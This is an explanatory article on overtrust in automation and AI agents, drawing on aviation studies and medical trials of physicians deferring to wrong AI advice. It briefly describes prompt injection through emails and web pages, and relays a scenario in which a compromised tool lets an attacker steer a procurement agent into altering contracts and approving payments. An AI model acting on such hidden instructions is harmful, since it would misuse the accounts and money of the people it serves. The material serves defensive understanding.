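# Overtrust in AI systems that control critical data and infrastructure

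## What is overtrust, and what changes when an AI system can act on its own?

Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability at the task warrants. Researchers first studied it mainly in aircraft cockpits, and later in hospitals and industrial control rooms, where people supervise equipment that usually works. Overtrust now also arises with AI systems, and by 2026 it has taken a new form as companies and private users have begun to let these systems use their email accounts, files, databases and payment cards. Overtrusting a chatbot may leave someone with a false belief, but a system that holds the company's bank login may also pay the wrong supplier before anyone notices.

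### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do a task properly, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output, or letting it act, without checking. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A clerk who doubts a piece of software may still use its figures because the deadline is ten minutes away, and a manager who thinks highly of it may check everything out of habit. Although the word "overtrust" refers to the attitude, overtrust is identified by behaviour.

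A spell-checker is very good at catching words that do not exist, such as "recieve". It is worse at catching real words in the wrong place, such as "form" for "from", and it underlines correctly spelled surnames. A writer overtrusts the tool if she sends off a contract because nothing is underlined. She undertrusts it if she still looks up every correction in a dictionary after it has handled ordinary words correctly for years. She is then relying on it less than its reliability warrants, and wasting time. Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. A writer with calibrated trust accepts the correction of "recieve", rereads the contract for "form", and ignores the line under her client's name.

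Overtrust does not depend on how things turn out. A writer who never rereads, and happens to make no mistakes that week, was lucky.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on how much harm its errors do. Accuracy of 99% is more than enough for sorting newsletters, but it may not be enough for paying invoices without checks. Suppose an assistant pays 99 in 100 invoices correctly and sends the other payment to the wrong account, where it can't be recovered. If the average invoice is for $5,000, the expected loss is $50 per unchecked payment. A check that catches half the errors saves an average of $25 per payment, which will usually cover a few minutes of a clerk's time.

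The reliability of AI systems also changes quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI agents could not yet plan and book travel, because their failure rates rose as tasks got longer. By the autumn, Meta was offering a personal agent called Muse and advertising it for such errands (Meta, *Introducing Muse in the UK*, 2026). People who still judge agents by what they could do the previous winter may well undertrust them, while a month of successful grocery orders may lead someone to overtrust them with a tax payment.

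### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A writer makes an error of commission by letting a spell-checker change a misspelt "definitely" to "defiantly", and an error of omission by overlooking "form" typed for "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. Bengio and colleagues report both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation. They also cite evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias arises partly because people want to save effort and partly because they trust the machine's judgement more than their own.

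Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It overlaps with automation bias, and some researchers would treat them as one concept because either can lead to a missed problem. They differ roughly in timing. Automation bias occurs at a decision, when a person treats a system's recommendation, or the absence of a warning, as settling the matter. It can happen the first time someone uses a system. Complacency requires a run of good performance, during which the person's attention drifts to other work, and they may never see the faulty output.

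### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as give answers. The model at the centre is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The rest is ordinary software around it, and the cycle runs roughly like this. A user sets a goal. The software passes the goal to the model together with a description of the available tools. The model's output may be a reply to the user, or it may be a request in a fixed format to use one of the tools, for instance to search a mailbox for the word "invoice". The software carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or something stops it. (Because emails and web pages enter the model in the same way as the user's wishes, an attacker can sometimes steer an agent by hiding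 instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection.)

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes this design. It is joint guidance issued in May 2026 with government cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Besides the model and its tools, the guidance lists outside data sources, a memory, a planning process and "triggers", which are conditions, such as the arrival of an email, that start the agent working without anyone typing a request. Some agents can create further agents to handle parts of a job.

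What an agent can do depends on its privileges, the permissions that a computer system grants to a user, program or agent. For example, a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Organisations often grant agents many more privileges than their tasks need. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

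Agents also need credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a system that their holder may act. The makers of consumer agents have worked to keep credentials away from the model. Muse pays through a service that generates a separate digital version of the user's card, Meta says. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can fill in a login from the user's password manager, and according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, its payment wallet hides the card details from the agent and from the shop. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* also describes Dots signing in to websites without exposing the saved passwords to the model. These measures guard against a leaked password or card number, but they do less about what happens after the login, when the agent can do whatever its privileges allow inside the account.

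The last piece is the approval prompt, a request an agent shows a person before it acts. Muse shows one before every purchase. For many other tasks, Meta lets users decide whether the agent may proceed without asking each time, and for how long. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* reported that Muse's default setting produced prompts for only some actions. OpenAI presents it as an improvement that Dots now ask less often for permission the user has already given.

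### From advice to action

A hypothetical wholesaler with forty employees gives an AI assistant access to its email, shared files and payment account. A regular supplier mistakenly sends the same $8,400 invoice twice, a week apart and under slightly different file names.

If the assistant only advises, it adds a line to the morning summary recommending that the clerk pay an $8,400 invoice due Friday. She thinks she has seen the invoice before, checks the ledger, and ignores the advice, losing two minutes to the assistant's mistake. If she doesn't check, she commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, but she still has to make the payment herself.

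If the assistant can act, it pays the invoice at six in the morning, emails the supplier a confirmation and moves the file to a folder for settled bills, without first giving anyone advice to accept or reject. Somebody then has to notice the mistake from a bank statement that shows only two payments to a familiar company, and the firm has to ask for its money back. Bengio and colleagues note that other AI systems produce text or images for people to review, whereas an agent's failure can do harm directly, with no opportunity for anyone to step in.

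Some actions are harder to reverse than others. The assistant can redraft an email or rename a file again, but it cannot unsend a message, and a payment or a deletion without a backup may be just as final. Reading can also lead to irreversible harm, because once an assistant has copied a confidential file into a message to an outsider, the firm can't undo the disclosure.

An approval prompt falls between the two arrangements. The clerk sees a box with the supplier's name, the amount and a button, so she is again receiving advice. But her position is weaker than it was with the morning summary, because accepting now takes one click, refusing may mean extra work, and the box may not mention last week's payment.

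Giving the assistant authority to act also changes when the firm decides whether to trust it. When the assistant only gives advice, the clerk makes a new decision on every invoice. With delegated authority (the power to read, change, spend or decide that a person or organisation hands to an AI system), the firm decides once, on the day it grants that authority, and the decision covers every later payment, including kinds of payment that nobody had in mind. The clerk is left to monitor the assistant, and people tend to become complacent when they monitor a system that is nearly always right. This is probably the main reason to treat agents as a separate case, since a person could be careful with advice for years and still be a poor supervisor of an assistant that acts.

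How much harm a mistake can do depends on how the firm has deployed the assistant. In discussing how AI systems might escape human control, Bengio and colleagues point to the criticality of the systems an AI works with, its access to resources and channels such as the internet, and its permissions to take specific actions. The same factors apply to ordinary errors. An assistant that can pay no more than $500, and only to suppliers already on a list, cannot make the $8,400 mistake, however unreliable it is.

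### Perceived and actual security

Perceived security is how well protected people believe a system is, while actual security is how well protected it is, measured by what its safeguards stop. The wholesaler could learn about perceived security by asking its staff. To learn about actual security, it would have to run tests, such as submitting a duplicate invoice and seeing whether it gets paid.

People can feel safer while their protection gets worse, because their confidence rests mostly on things they can see, such as a prompt, an activity log or a quiet month. Suppose the wholesaler's clerk checks every payment in the first month and finds nothing wrong. After six months the firm drops approval for payments under $1,000 and, because the assistant has been so useful, connects it to the personnel files as well. The firm is now at its most confident, but it has removed a check and enlarged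 its attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could get into a system or influence it. The quiet months are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the record looks clean when nobody notices a duplicate payment.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs record all of this as the work of a trusted agent, so the actions look legitimate to an auditor and the attack takes longer to discover.

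People can also feel less secure than they are. If the wholesaler starts to compare every payment with its purchase orders, it will probably find errors it never knew about, and staff may feel less secure than they did the month before, even though the firm is better protected. Safeguards also tend to be a nuisance, and a blocked payment is more noticeable than a prevented loss. OpenAI writes of Dots that users "need to feel comfortable trusting it with the things that matter". That comfort is perceived security, and whether it is justified depends on the safeguards.

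### Delegation by late 2026

Consumers have adopted these agents quickly. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, citing the company's call with investors, reported that about a quarter of users engage with it daily. The most common use is shopping. Reports differ on how much people spend. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* gave an average of $200 per purchase, while the Asianet Newsable article reported that more than a quarter of users average above $200 per purchase. Either way, people are letting the agent spend amounts they would care about losing.

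The 10 million figure counts accounts, and not all of those people will have connected a mailbox or a card. However, when people in the UK sign up with an existing Meta account, Meta automatically connects Facebook, Instagram and Threads if they are grouped together in its account settings.

OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Meta's Muse, at first for individual subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets them access. Engadget noted that linking more accounts makes the agent more capable but also gives it access to more of the user's email, files and browser sessions.

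OpenAI has switched Dots on by default for its large corporate customers. It is also testing specialist versions with their own credentials and access to company systems, in areas that include procurement and invoice processing, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta’s Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026), so the wholesaler's assistant is a fairly ordinary product. Some companies, however, have restricted Muse's access because of security concerns, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give stricter advice than OpenAI's or Meta's default settings reflect. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An assistant that reads a company's email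 and pays its bills has broad access and does sensitive work, so it falls outside that advice.

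## Why do people rely on automated systems more than the systems deserve?

Researchers had explanations for overtrust long before AI agents could run a company's mailbox or pay its bills. Much of the theory comes from simulator studies, where experimenters can make the equipment fail and count how often people notice.

### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people who did a job with an automated aid to people who did it without one. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main task was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into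 its red zone.

Half the students had a monitoring aid that displayed the action to take when an event occurred. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about two in five, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also carried out an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter carried out all six.

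The aid still raised the students' overall score from 83.7 correct responses to 88.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. But the aid alone would have scored 88. The students caught nearly half of its mistakes, then lost almost as many points by responding wrongly, or not at all, when its messages were correct.

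On average, the students guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, which can happen because acting on a message takes less effort than looking elsewhere on the screen. The students were taking part for course credit and had nothing to lose by making an error, so the exact rates may not carry over to a cockpit.

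Professionals make the same kinds of error, though the effect looks smaller. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviewed 74 studies, most of them from aviation and healthcare, and pooled the four most comparable experiments. Clinicians in those experiments made wrong decisions in 54% of cases with faulty computer output and in 42% without it. She estimated that faulty output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The evidence is narrow, since three of the four experiments concerned the reading of heart traces and two showed no statistically clear effect on their own.

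Goddard sees clearer evidence of automation bias in how often a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and changes to a wrong one. Four studies found this in between 6% and 11% of cases. In one of them, consulting the system led clinicians to a correct diagnosis they had not had before in 12% of cases, and away from a correct one in 6%. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of cases changed for the worse. In *Automation bias*, the published version of the review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) write that decision support improves performance in most studies, and that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

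### Attention goes elsewhere

People who supervise a reliable system usually have other work that takes their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

People tend to miss more failures when they monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, describes two experiments that support this. In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, people who only had to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's, people who monitored highly reliable automation alongside several other tasks detected far fewer. Because the participants might have been too inexperienced,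 or the failures unrealistically frequent, researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and then with rare faults, and got the same results.

Even diligent people who don't think highly of a machine can become complacent in this way. In Skitka's simulator, students had to correct the joystick constantly to track a target, while the gauges stayed in their normal range nearly all the time, so a student who wanted to do well had good reason to watch the target. An accounts clerk who has to keep answering the phone is in much the same position. In the laboratory, giving people the task back for a while helped. Participants who had monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes were substantially better at spotting failures once the automation took over again.

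### Trust grows when nothing seems to go wrong

Good performance can also lead people to trust a system too much. According to Lee and See, people usually have to rely on a system before they can see how it performs, and their trust rises when it performs well. As they trust it more, they check it less often, so they miss some of its faults and their trust can keep rising. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

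Trust also responds slowly. Lee and Moray studied operators of simulated industrial processes and found that a first-order differential equation could describe how trust changes after a fault. The simplest equation of that type is dT/dt = (P − T)/τ, where T is a person's current trust, P is the level that the system's present performance would justify, and τ is the time trust takes to close about 63% of the gap between them. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

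An operator's trust will therefore be out of date whenever performance changes faster than τ allows trust to adjust. If an overnight update makes an AI agent worse at matching invoices, its users will probably trust it as much as they did the day before. The equation also assumes that users notice the failures, since unnoticed failures can't lower their trust.

### Deferring to the machine and sharing the responsibility

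Some people trust a system before they have used it. Muir and Moray, in work that Lee and See review, gave operators a written description of what an automatic controller was for, and the operators began with a high level of faith in it. Goddard's review includes an experiment in which people were predisposed to trust an automated aid over a human one, and evidence that people rely more on a system with a better pedigree, such as one that its makers present as an expert. In another study in that review, physicians were more likely to accept a system's advice when they were less confident of their own diagnosis. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when wrong suggestions appeared to come from an AI product, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

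In Skitka's simulator, students who agreed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy tended to make more errors with it. The correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.59 for wrong instructions followed. These students were right that the aid raised scores on average, but knowing this did not help them spot the dozen events on which it failed.

The feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map correlated with errors at least as strongly (0.44 and 0.66). The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their errors to themselves. Older evidence, though, suggests that people do less when they share a duty. In an experiment Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

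She then tested whether a human colleague would help, comparing 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs who flew together. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who flew alone. This does not show that partners relied on each other, since the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

Skitka also varied the instructions. Telling students that they must verify every message made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message, so an approval prompt may not make a company's staff look carefully. Students whose training explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make these two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, against 3.84 for students with ordinary training. The added explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced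 events they missed.

### Losing the skill to step in

Relying on a system for a long time also leaves people less able to do without it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this loss of ability in factories and other plants where an operator watches an automatic controller and takes over when something goes wrong. Researchers now call it the out-of-the-loop problem.

Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated system may have become a novice again. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has had no such preparation and must act on very little information, probably in unusual conditions, because something has already gone wrong.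 She also worried that later supervisors of automated plants, unlike the first, would never have done the work by hand.

Loss of skill can increase reliance. Lee and See report that operators tend to choose manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust in the system is low, and automation when the reverse is true. A bookkeeper who has not reconciled an account for two years has good reason to doubt her figures when they differ from the assistant's.

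Monitoring is hard even for someone who has kept the skill. Bainbridge, citing earlier studies of vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. In her view, requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit seems to conflict with the near-perfect scores of Thackray and Touchstone's participants, but failures may have been more frequent in their experiment than in a real control room.

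Bainbridge's deepest objection is that the monitor's task is impossible. A company installs a controller to make better decisions than the operator would, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The objection applies fairly strongly to an agent that reads 600 contracts and proposes changes to 40, since a reviewer who reads only those 40 will not find an error in the other 560.

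### Is it a bias or a sensible saving of effort?

Checking takes time, and a person who checked everything would lose much of the benefit of having a machine. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray, cited by Lee and See, proposed that operators who look at reliable equipment only occasionally may be striking the best available balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of a failure. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

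Suppose that checking one of an agent's actions takes 20 seconds, that one action in 2,000 is dangerous, and that a careful check catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Each check then has a 0.0005 × 0.9 = 0.00045 probability of preventing harm. Checking saves time on average only if the harm would take more than 20 / 0.00045 = 44,444 seconds, or about 12 hours of work, to repair.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, each action takes 20 seconds to check, and a dangerous one comes up about once every 20 working days. A clerk who checks everything spends about 11 hours a month checking. If the dangerous action is a duplicate payment that takes an hour to sort out, checking saves her less than an hour a month, so she would be right to stop. If the action destroys a year's work (about 2,000 hours), each check saves an average of 54 minutes, and skipping it is reckless.

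An easily repaired action and a ruinous one may look the same on the screen, with one line of text and one button. Suppose that 99 of every 100 dangerous actions take an hour to repair and the other takes 2,000 hours. The average repair time is then about 21 hours, which makes checking everything worthwhile, though not by a wide margin. But the clerk will meet the ruinous action only about once in eight years, and until then her experience will suggest that checking is a waste of time. She would do better to check only the irreversible actions, if she could tell which they were.

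The 90% detection rate is also optimistic. The students in Skitka's study detected only about a third of the wrong instructions, even though they had perfectly accurate gauges to check against. At a detection rate of 35%, a 20-second check is worth making only if the harm exceeds about 32 hours of work.

The wish to save effort explains much of this reliance, especially why people miss problems that the system doesn't report, since catching those requires constant monitoring. It explains less well why people follow wrong advice. The students in Skitka's study believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and they could have checked each one by glancing at the gauges. The clinicians who changed a right answer to a wrong one had already worked out the right answer, so changing it saved them no effort.

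Even so, deferring to the system may have been a good policy for those clinicians, since in at least two of the studies its advice corrected more of their answers than it made wrong. A person who follows advice that is usually better than her own judgement will sometimes make a mistake as a result. Her reliance becomes a bias when she gives the advice more weight than its record justifies, or the same weight when much more is at stake. The experiments show that people give advice too much weight at least some of the time. They provide less evidence about whether people adjust for higher stakes, because a student in a simulator or a doctor answering test questions has little to lose.

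### Why better systems can be harder to supervise

As a system improves, checking its actions becomes less worthwhile. If only one action in 20,000 is dangerous, a 20-second check is worth the time only when the harm exceeds about 123 hours of work, so a sensible person checks less. People also get worse at the checks they still make. Goddard cites several studies in which people became more complacent with systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable. She also notes that less reliable systems can lead to better human performance because users stay alert.

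A tenfold improvement in the system can therefore bring much less than a tenfold improvement in safety. Suppose one action in 200 is dangerous and an alert supervisor catches 90% of the dangerous ones, so that one action in 2,000 does harm. Now suppose the system improves until only one action in 2,000 is dangerous. The supervisor now hardly ever sees an error, and if they catch only 10% as a result, about one action in 2,200 does harm, which is almost no improvement. If they still catch half, one action in 4,000 does harm, so harm is halved although dangerous actions have fallen tenfold.

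The errors that remain also tend to look normal. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it. If a valve opens a little further each hour to make up for a leak, the level stays steady and the operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open. She argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, but warns against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

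The type of error also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people use an aid that worked correctly many times and then failed. Accuracy fell much more when the aid gave wrong advice than when it gave none. A mistaken proposal from an AI agent resembles wrong advice, because it is fully worked out and in the same format as the good ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

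### People also reject good automation

People sometimes reject automation instead of deferring to it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. According to Lee and See, operators in paper mills also rejected automated controllers, and so gave up some of the benefits. Lee and See also review an experiment in which the experimenters built an automated system from the participants' own behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in their own ability than in the system.

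People often become reluctant to use an automated system after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction researchers now call algorithm aversion. Lee and See describe research by Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that people who expect automation to be perfect at first may abandon it once they find that it isn't. People in that research were also more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. Lost trust comes back slowly. Someone who has returned to manual control of a pump can't see how well the automatic controller would now perform, so improving the controller can't restore their trust.

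The same person can show both overtrust and algorithm aversion, because people can react only to the errors they see. An obvious early mistake may put someone off a system that performs better than they do, while a year without visible mistakes may lead them to stop checking its work. Lee and See add that the loss of trust is often specific to the system that failed. After a fault in one automatic controller, operators did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A manager who sees an AI agent write a clumsy email may start rewriting all of its drafts but still let it pay the suppliers, where its mistakes are much harder to see.

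## Do experts still accept wrong advice from current AI systems?

Experts still accept wrong advice from current AI systems, including those who have had training about the risk. The best controlled evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors written cases with known answers, control the advice they receive, and score their responses. The systems in Goddard's review predate today's large language models, which can support a wrong diagnosis with fluent, plausible reasons.

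### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

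Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received flawed advice also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, and the advice contained an error in only three. If the advice did no harm on the other three, physicians lost about 28 points on the cases where it was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

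The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. An earlier trial suggests that it may not have. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians in Pakistan with similar training averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. The two trials may have used different cases, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But some of the 14-point difference may be help that the physicians didn't get, rather than harm from flawed advice.

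The researchers planted the errors, so they measured how physicians respond to wrong advice, whatever its source. It therefore matters little here that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, though newer models should change how often wrong advice occurs.

### More right answers, and some new wrong ones

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that an AI system made by itself. Their system, CORA, answers dermatology questions and shows cited passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer.

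Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The 736 decisions break down like this:

| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians corrected 110 of their errors and made 23 new ones, a net gain of 87 correct decisions out of 736, or 11.8 percentage points. Nearly one in five of the 128 errors that remained were on questions the physicians had first answered correctly. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would not detect these new errors.

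CORA's answer was wrong in 17 of the 23 reversals. In the other six, the physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given, so its advice can't have directly caused the change.

When CORA contradicted a right answer, the physicians' own judgement was the only protection, and they gave way in 17 of 48 such cases (35%). These reversals make up only 2.3% of all decisions because CORA rarely contradicted a right answer. A more accurate system would do so even less often, which would lower the 2.3% but not necessarily the 35%.

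Whether physicians accepted CORA's wrong answers seems to have depended largely on the citations. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported CORA, but in 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. It was reasonable to look at the sources, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least one source seemed supportive and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

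These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations, so physicians who were already unsure of their answers may have judged the sources more favorably. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from taking a second look.

Other trials also find gains on average. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US clinicians a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first. Among those who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians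 did better on average with language models than without them, although the effects varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial.

### An estimate pulled towards the machine's

An AI's answer can also mislead a doctor who doesn't accept it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate shown. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

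With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a sample needs 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, and the AI's influence on that decision did slightly more harm than good. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the expert moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, and the move was right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

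The 38 wrong moves are 7% of all aided estimates, within the 6% to 11% that Goddard found in older studies. Some may be due to chance, since an expert whose estimate was near 25% could land on the other side of it two weeks later without any help. No group repeated the task without the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has seen. They modelled the final estimate as a weighted average, F = (1 − w)I + wA, where I is the expert's independent estimate, A is the AI's, and w is the weight the expert gives to the AI. The fitted weights were 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. At these weights, a pathologist who would have estimated 20% but sees an AI estimate of 40% ends up at about 29%. If 20% was right, the sample now goes for a test that may miss a mutation because the sample contains too few tumour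 cells.

Giving a second opinion nearly half the weight is reasonable when it is about as good as one's own. The experts did give less weight to the AI's poor estimates, but still moved towards them.

### What changes the size of the effect

Experience helps experts resist wrong advice in nearly every study, but the studies disagree on how much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, the share of scans rated as normal stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers when the AI raised false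 alarms, but fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers.

The mammography and aneurysm studies may have reached different results because they were set up differently. In the mammography experiment, the system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, so the radiologists had some reason to trust it by the time it gave wrong ones. The aneurysm study had only nine readers, too few to conclude that wrong suggestions don't sway experienced readers.

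*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes two earlier studies. In one, correct AI output helped the most junior readers most, and in the other, inexperienced readers were the most susceptible to wrong suggestions. Keeping the tool away from novices would therefore deny it to the readers who benefit most when it is correct.

Time pressure did not make the pathologists switch to a wrong answer more often. They did so 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it. But when they switched under the countdown, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. The weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

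Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. Using the AI also raised average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. A supervisor who asks staff whether they are confident in an AI-assisted decision may therefore be partly measuring how much they deferred to the AI.

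A more detailed display doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time with one display and 77.4% with another, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They accepted more of the advice whether it was right or wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a better result from 72 physicians who received ChatGPT-5.1 advice containing planted errors. Those who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a coloured rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The rating came from three other language models, so it may have helped by giving the physicians new information about whether the advice was right.

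*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 US clinicians on treatment decisions. Inaccurate AI predictions made their decisions worse, and letting the AI abstain partly offset this. But when it abstained, clinicians became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated.

The effect of seeing the AI's answer first is less clear. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did as well overall as those who saw it second, and better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These results are compatible because the AI scored 87% on its own, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial therefore offers little evidence about what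 happens when the AI is badly wrong. The clinicians' diagnoses also influenced the AI when it went second. Its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% where it had not.

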